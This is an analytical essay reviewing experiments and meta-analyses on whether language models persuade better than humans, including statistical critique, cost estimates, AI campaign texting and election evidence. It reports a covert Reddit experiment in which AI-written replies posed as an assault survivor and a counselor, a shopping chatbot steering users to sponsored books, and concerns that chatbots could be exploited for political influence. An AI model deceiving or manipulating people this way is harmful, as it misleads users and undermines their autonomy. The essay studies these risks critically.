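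weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

The sample sizes and confidence interval that Hölbling and colleagues published imply that the true effects have a standard deviation (τ, or tau) of about 0.10. Their largest comparison has 4,511 participants and their smallest have 300, so the squared standard errors (SE²) are roughly 0.001 and 0.013. If every comparison had the same true effect, the largest would get about 15 times as much weight as one of the smallest. Adding τ² = 0.01 to both SE² values reduces that to about twice as much.

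Heterogeneity is the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between experiments rather than from chance. The usual measure, I², is the share of the total variation that is heterogeneity. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, so about three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences.

τ is more useful than I² for judging how large the real differences are. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a τ of 0.10 means that a model's true lead typically varies by about 2.5 points from one experiment to another. I² depends partly on sample size. If every experiment had ten times as many participants, sampling error would shrink and I² would rise to about 97%, although the true effects would be no further apart.

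### Before language models

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. The AI included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Overall, AI was as persuasive as humans. It was less effective than humans at changing what people intended to do, but its effects on perceptions, attitudes and behavior did not differ significantly from theirs.

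Huang and Wang's paper appeared in August 2023, five months after GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about current models. One of its findings contradicts the later pattern. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI changed behavior more than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chats. This may be because older chatbots were poor at conversation.

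### The twelve comparisons

Hölbling and colleagues looked only for studies of language models. They searched five databases for papers with a word such as "persuasion" and a term such as "LLM" or "AI" in the title, and found 112 after removing duplicates. They read 49 in full and kept seven. Most of the others lacked a valid comparison with humans, and four were missing statistics that their authors did not supply when asked. The seven papers provided 12 effects from 17,422 participants.

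| Outcome | Language model | Human comparison | Effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prolific participants competing for bonuses | 1 | 708 |
| Policy views after a chat | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | A teacher's video and campaign ads | 2 | 8,411 |
| Policy views after a debate | GPT-4 | Prolific participants arguing an assigned side | 2 | 600 |
| Views or intentions after a health story | GPT-4 | Stories from published research | 2 | 734 |
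| Agreement with propaganda | GPT-3 | Articles from covert campaigns | 1 | 4,116 |
| Ratings of vaccination messages | GPT-3 | Messages from the CDC | 2 | 1,245 |
| Policy views after a short message | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Messages by lay writers | 2 | 1,608 |

Only three of the 12 pooled effects, those from the quiz and the debates, compare a model with a person who could reply. The pool does not include the trial in which GPT-4 beat political consultants or Anthropic's 2024 test, in which human writers scored highest.

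Nearly half the participants come from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with videos. In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The researchers compared it with a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college. They chose the video because it had worked well in earlier research. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained.

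The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three issues and ordinary campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The ads did slightly better, by 0.06 points on the same scale (P = 0.018), but the share of people who supported the policy was practically the same.

Hölbling and colleagues' choice of outcomes is also debatable. They meant to use the measure in each paper that was closest to a real change in belief or behavior. But for Karinshak and colleagues' study of vaccination messages, they used readers' ratings of the messages, although the study had also measured attitudes to vaccination.

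### An average close to zero

The pooled difference was g = 0.02 in the models' favor, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the models would lead by half a point, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. This is good evidence that the average difference across these experiments was small. Most of the individual experiments were too small to estimate the difference this precisely.

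The average lead can be small even if models were more persuasive than people in some experiments and less persuasive in others. If a model leads by 5 points in one experiment and trails by 4 in another, its average lead is also half a point. With a τ of 0.10, the true lead in a new experiment of the same general kind could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.26, or from 5 points behind to 6 points ahead. This wider range is more relevant to someone planning a campaign or assessing a risk, because they will face one specific setting.

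Publication bias could also inflate the average if researchers publish small studies mainly when the results are striking. Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report systematically different effects, was significant (P = 0.018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the distribution of results, added none. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of bias is low and point to one small comparison, personalized GPT-4 in the debates, that had an unusually large effect.

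Neither test is very informative with only 12 effects. The larger studies also differed in design from the smaller ones. The largest compared models with videos and real propaganda, while the smallest compared GPT-4 with debaters recruited on Prolific. The small studies could favor models more because their human baseline was weaker, even if no studies are missing.

### Explaining the differences with too little data

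Hölbling and colleagues next tested whether the model, the format or the subject could explain the variation. None did so significantly by itself. When they put all three into one regression, it explained 82% of the variation between experiments, and several factors became significant. The regression is:

predicted g = 0.442 − 0.494 (static message) − 0.221 (politics) − 0.271 (quiz or propaganda) + 0.219 (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5) − 0.236 (Claude)

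The 0.442 is the prediction for an interactive conversation about health with GPT-4. Other predictions come from adding the terms that apply.

| Interactive comparison | Calculation | Predicted g | Among the 12 effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on politics | 0.442 − 0.221 | 0.221 | Yes |
| Claude on politics | 0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 | −0.015 | Yes |
| Claude in a quiz | 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 | −0.065 | Yes |
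| GPT-4 on health | 0.442 | 0.442 | No |

In the regression, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in political chats and Claude wasn't, but the two models were mostly compared with different kinds of human persuasion. The GPT-4 figure comes entirely from the debates with Prolific participants. Converting the two odds ratios from those debates to g and averaging them gives 0.22, so the regression only reproduces the debates' result. The Claude figure comes mainly from the chats that were compared with videos, so the −0.236 for Claude mixes the difference between the two language models with the difference between an amateur debater and a polished video. When Chen and colleagues tested models from four companies on the same issues in 2025, Claude models were the most persuasive.

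The term for GPT-3, 0.219, has a similar problem. It is the gap between two pairs of results, one for vaccination messages by GPT-3 that researchers had picked and edited, and the other for health stories by GPT-4. These are the only health texts by GPT-3 and the only static texts by GPT-4 in the pool, so the term doesn't show that GPT-3 does better against humans than GPT-4 does.

No two of the 12 effects differ only in format, so the regression estimates the −0.494 for static messages indirectly. It combines the 0.273 gap between GPT-4's debates and its stories with a 0.221 adjustment for subject, because the debates were about politics and the stories about health. The adjustment comes from comparing GPT-3's policy messages with its vaccination messages. When Hölbling and colleagues tested format alone, static messages did 0.048 worse than conversations, about a tenth of the regression's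 estimate, and the difference was not significant.

This is overfitting, which happens when a regression has so many adjustable numbers that it can match almost any data. For example, a straight line can fit any two points exactly. This regression uses six numbers (a starting value and five adjustments) to describe 12 effects, which cover only seven combinations of model, format and subject. A good fit was nearly guaranteed, so the 82% is very weak evidence that the regression would predict the result of a new experiment. Hölbling and colleagues also warn about overfitting.

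The regression also gets the direction wrong for one experiment in the pool, the quiz. It predicts that humans would narrowly beat Claude, but Claude won, with a lead of about 0.18 when each answer is treated as a separate yes-or-no outcome. Either the regression fits the quiz badly or the data behind the regression understate Claude's lead. The quiz has about a twelfth of the total weight, so an error of this size would move the pooled average by only 0.02.

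The paper also has a smaller inconsistency in how it counts formats. Its description of the data gives five interactive effects and seven static ones, which matches the list of studies, but its test of format gives four interactive and eight static. If the test used those counts, it treated one interactive effect as static.

A later experiment came close to the untested combination. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (2025), GPT-4o discussed HPV vaccination with participants. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among its data. A lead of 0.442 would be 11 points on the scale used above, but GPT-4o did not outperform standard health messages.

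### A second meta-analysis, by AI agents

AutoSynthesis is a system of AI agents that carries out a meta-analysis, from the literature search to the final report. In July 2026, Taherinezhad and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who did the earlier meta-analysis, tested it on the same topic. It ran on GPT-5.4 mini, took about half an hour and cost around $1.50. It pooled 20 effects from what it counted as eight studies and found that models were more persuasive than humans (g = 0.143, interval 0.059 to 0.226, I² = 88%).

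The researchers describe this as broadly similar to the earlier 0.02 because the gap is less than 0.20, a tolerance that other researchers have used for reanalyses. That tolerance is too wide here, because 0.20 is 5 points on the scale used above, as large as many of the leads in this field. The two intervals overlap only between 0.06 and 0.09, and only one of the results is statistically significant.

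The higher figure still isn't good evidence that models had pulled ahead, because much of the difference comes from what the system included:

- It asked how model-written messages compare with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", so a neutral text could count as the opponent. The third experiment by Bai and colleagues is on its list, although that experiment had no human-written persuasive texts.
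- It appears to count all three of Bai and colleagues' experiments twice, once from the published paper and once from an earlier draft with a different title.
- It missed the chatbot-and-video experiments and the health stories, in which models had done no better than the human material. Leaving those four effects out of the earlier meta-analysis would raise its average from 0.02 to roughly 0.05.
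- It included a study of which messages people prefer. The lead researcher of the earlier meta-analysis judged that study irrelevant.

The 20 effects also come from only about 11 separate experiments, because the system took several measures from some of them, including three from each of the two vaccination experiments. When the same readers rate a message, judge its arguments and report their attitudes, their answers tend to agree, so three measures provide less information than three experiments would. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together, accounts for this with a three-level model, which groups effects by experiment and estimates the variation within and between experiments separately. The standard method that AutoSynthesis used treats all 20 effects as independent, which probably makes its interval too narrow.

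The patterns by subject and model also changed. In the earlier regression, models did better on health than on politics, and Claude did worse than GPT-4. In the AutoSynthesis results, models led humans by 0.18 on politics but were level with them on health, and Claude had the highest average of any model. All the Claude data came from the quiz. With so few studies, adding or dropping one can reverse a finding about where models do best.

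The overall average varies less when researchers use similar rules for including studies. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, covered eight studies with 20,184 participants, and its pooled difference was 0.01.

### Why the average doesn't describe the 2026 models

The newest language model in Hölbling and colleagues' pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. AutoSynthesis searched 14 months later, but its pool has no model from 2026 either. It also leaves out the contests between language models and expert humans, which were already public.

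Adding those contests would barely change a pooled average. The AI led the different groups of humans by 4 to 8 points, or about 0.16 to 0.33 if the standard deviation is 25. Even a new study with a lead of 0.25 and no sampling error would have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, compared with about 770 for the existing 12 effects together, so it would raise the average only from 0.02 to about 0.05. A pooled average treats GPT-3 in 2021 and GPT-5.4 in 2026 as examples of the same thing, which is reasonable for a history of the research but a poor way to estimate what current models can do.

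The earlier meta-analysis also doesn't explain why newer models outperform humans. Tadepalli writes that the model, format and topic explained most of the variation, and that this is why frontier models are pulling ahead in live conversation. But this claim relies on the overfitted regression, in which GPT-3 did better than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues found that the average moved from slightly favoring humans toward zero as they added newer studies, but they note that this may reflect the move to interactive and personalized designs instead of better models.

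The 2026 contests allow more informative pooling. Hackenburg and colleagues combined individual conversations from three studies that used the same issues, rating scale and type of control group, and found no meaningful heterogeneity between them. Three studies are too few to show much variation, and one team ran them all. But the result suggests that much of the 76% heterogeneity in the earlier meta-analysis came from mixing vaccination ratings, quiz answers and political chats, and that pooling experiments with a common design could give a much clearer answer.

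## From paid participants to real audiences

Nearly everyone in these experiments had signed up to take part and was paid. The policy conversations in the 2026 contests typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for a campaign to get that much attention from people who aren't paid. People who would never join a survey panel may also respond differently. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers checked, but everyone in those subgroups had joined a panel.

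### Reach and effect

Chen and colleagues built their 2025 comparison of chatbots and videos around this problem. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's point that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. In its simplest form:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

Suppose volunteers talk to 10,000 voters and win over 4% of them, while a chatbot wins over 8% but gets only 1,000 voters to talk. The volunteers gain 400 supporters and the chatbot gains 80, even though it is twice as persuasive per conversation. It would need 5,000 conversations to match them. But one program can hold thousands of conversations at once, and if the chatbot talked to 100,000 voters, it would gain 8,000 supporters, 20 times as many as the volunteers.

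The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. In the 2026 contests, the AI's effect on policy attitudes was 1.4 to 2.7 times the humans', depending on the group, so a modest difference in reach could cancel or outweigh its advantage.

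### What a persuaded voter costs

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. The researchers used this figure to estimate what a campaign would pay for each person it persuaded.

For advertisements, they assumed that a video shown before a YouTube clip would have 1% of the effect it had in the experiment, because experiment participants had to watch and were told to pay attention. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per thousand views, showing the ad to 2,000 people costs $100.

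They tried three ways of finding people for the chatbots to talk to, then divided the cost of a conversation by the full 5%. The last column of the table uses a different assumption, explained below.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded person, as published | Cost if every method keeps 14% of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
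| Chatbot, through an ad on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

Simon quotes the range from the journal version, $48 to $75, as a sign that AI persuasion is cheap. But the chatbots look cheaper than the ads only because the calculation cuts the ads' effect by 99% and doesn't reduce the chatbots' effect at all. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the ads' effect would survive in the real world, got answers from 1% to 60% with a median of 14%, and used the lowest. They had reason to be cautious, because field experiments often find that campaign contact has almost no effect. Still, if the ads kept just over 2% of their effect, they would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot.

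Applying the 14% to chatbots too is probably too harsh. Someone who has clicked on an ad and typed a message is already paying some attention, which isn't true of everyone who sits through a YouTube ad. But the researchers counted people who typed even a single statement to the chatbot, whereas participants in the experiment typically took four turns. They also found that people on Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta. The calculations show what the cost comparison depends on, but they don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

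Few people who saw the $1 offer went on to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 73 (about 0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots would be hard to use on a large scale.

The models have since improved. In the 2026 follow-up by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by about one and a half times as much as a campaign video did. If the longer-term effect grew in proportion, the published chatbot costs would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49, though people would be no more likely to click on the ad.

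### A covert test on Reddit

One team tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI had used for its offline test. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), they used dozens of accounts and reviewed the replies before posting them. The accounts made more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes some in which the model posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

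Linch puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds, even though they used GPT-4o, which was far from the best persuader in later contests. But nobody randomly assigned posters to receive a reply from a person or from the model. Forum users choose which posts to answer, and many may reply for fun or without much effort. If the AI accounts answered posts whose writers were easier to persuade, or replied sooner than human users did, they could rank highly without arguing better.

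The invented identities also make the comparison unfair. A reply about sexual assault may be more persuasive if it seems to come from a survivor, and an honest user can't claim a new life story for every thread. The 98th percentile result therefore reflects the false identities and the researchers' review as well as GPT-4o's arguments. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for harmful persuasion would probably lie too. That is a good reason to take the experiment seriously as evidence of risk, but it doesn't show whether the model or the people argued better.

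The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), so no one outside the team can settle these questions. The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

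Even without its flaws, this experiment would have only partly tested whether language models can persuade real audiences. People who post on r/ChangeMyView are unpaid, but unlike most voters, they have asked strangers to change their minds and they read the replies.

### How many voters text back

Campaigns in the 2026 US elections used chatbots to text people who hadn't asked to talk to one. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to persuade them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one.

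Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Only about 0.9% responded, or just over 10,000 people, according to figures the group gave for Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, describes a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted.

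A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). He said about 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. The two response rates can both be true if each person received between 4 and 12 texts. All these numbers come from campaigns or firms with a product to sell, and none of them measures whether anyone changed their mind.

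The reply rates are also weak evidence about AI. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. A volunteer who sent the same text would presumably get about as many replies, so low reply rates limit what a campaign can achieve by text whether a volunteer or an AI continues the conversation. The AI would be at a disadvantage only if people were less willing to talk to it.

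AI labels made little difference to paid participants, who were going to have the conversation anyway, but they might matter more to real audiences. Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, so distrust could stop a conversation before it starts. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about a political issue, and its subtitle refers to "AI penalties" in the United States and the United Kingdom. However, imagined reactions are weak evidence of what people do with a real text message.

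### What election results can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the midterms should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Yet Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. He infers that something other than AI persuasion moved voters.

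This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. If AI ads had shifted millions of votes, a large spending advantage should have produced some visible benefit. But the results can't show that the effect was zero, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Any persuasion before the final polls would also have shown up in those polls, so it wouldn't have produced a late swing.

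The money also paid for advertisements, whereas the experiments that most clearly favored AI tested conversations. The expected effect of conversations on an election is too small to detect. Suppose a campaign texted every voter in a state, 1.7% replied, and the chat raised support among those who replied by 20 percentage points, about what the models achieved on tuition in 2026. Support across the state would rise by 0.017 × 20, or 0.34 points. The polls were off by more than ten times that, though 0.34 points could still decide a very close race.

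The same caution applies when the side using AI wins. The Wisconsin candidate won easily, but the chatbot is unlikely to have been the reason, because it drew only about 10,000 replies from 1.1 million people.

A randomized trial on real voters could isolate the effect. Kousser and colleagues studied such a trial on a different subject, which Scimex describes in *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. The trial targeted about 148,000 Houston-area voters who were likely to distrust elections, and about half were randomly assigned to receive videos, texts and other messages about election security. The researchers measured turnout for everyone and found that the campaign didn't increase trust among the roughly 6,400 people they surveyed.

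A campaign could test a chatbot this way more efficiently by waiting until voters reply and then randomly assigning each of them to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. Detecting a 5-point difference in support takes about 1,600 people per group by the standard formula, or 3,200 in all. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign would need to text about 190,000 voters, or twice as many if only half of those who replied answered the survey afterwards. A third group talking to human volunteers would show whether the AI's advantage holds outside paid studies. The Wisconsin campaign had enough replies for all three groups.

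### Ability without influence

In an October 2026 assessment for the research group Forethought, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. His rating seems to contradict the contests in which AI beat canvassers and debaters because it covers much more than changing someone's view in a conversation. It also includes getting attention, building relationships, mass persuasion and creating new ideologies. He accepts that AI outperforms experts at narrow tasks in experiments, but gives more weight to his overall impression that it has had little effect in the world.

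Tadepalli and Simon attribute that lack of effect mainly to the difficulty of getting people's attention. Tadepalli adds that study participants treat the AI as a trusted source and may not hold their beliefs very strongly. He also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else replied.

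These are good reasons to doubt that persuasive AI has already transformed politics, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it is persuasive. Influence depends on how many people use a tool, how many others they reach with it and how well it works on those they reach, so low total influence could result from any of the three. Use was certainly low at first. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. And an influence operation whose posts nobody reads provides no evidence about whether those posts would persuade readers.

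Linch's impression of real-world effects has the same weakness when used to measure ability, although it may be a sensible guide to how worried to be today. Likewise, a 4-point lead over coached debaters doesn't show how many votes a campaign would gain.

The difficulty of getting people's attention also applies mainly to persuaders who don't run a chatbot that people already use. A company that does run one doesn't need to send a text and hope for a reply. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who gained control of such a system could exploit people's reliance on it for political information. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that developers could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The e-book experiment, in which a shopping chatbot steered people toward sponsored titles, was fairly close to this situation,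 but its participants were paid.

### Speech, relationships and other languages

The 2026 contests took place entirely in text. Speech would remove most of the speed advantage that the AI needed to beat coached debaters, because one of its 294-word replies would take about two minutes to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and the debaters could speak just as fast. A spoken contest might therefore be much closer, but nobody has run one with these models and persuaders, either remotely or face to face.

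Existing relationships could help human persuaders, but Chen and colleagues expected in 2025 that chatbots would also become more persuasive as users came to trust and grow attached to them. The contests can't test either possibility because they paired strangers.

All the participants in the 2026 contests were fluent in English. The experiments on chatbots and elections included Poland but had no human persuaders. Convos' chief executive told NPR that his company's chatbots reply "in any language". No one knows whether the chatbots would out-argue a skilled local canvasser in Polish or Hindi. A model that writes less naturally in another language or knows less about local politics could lose some of the lead it has in English.
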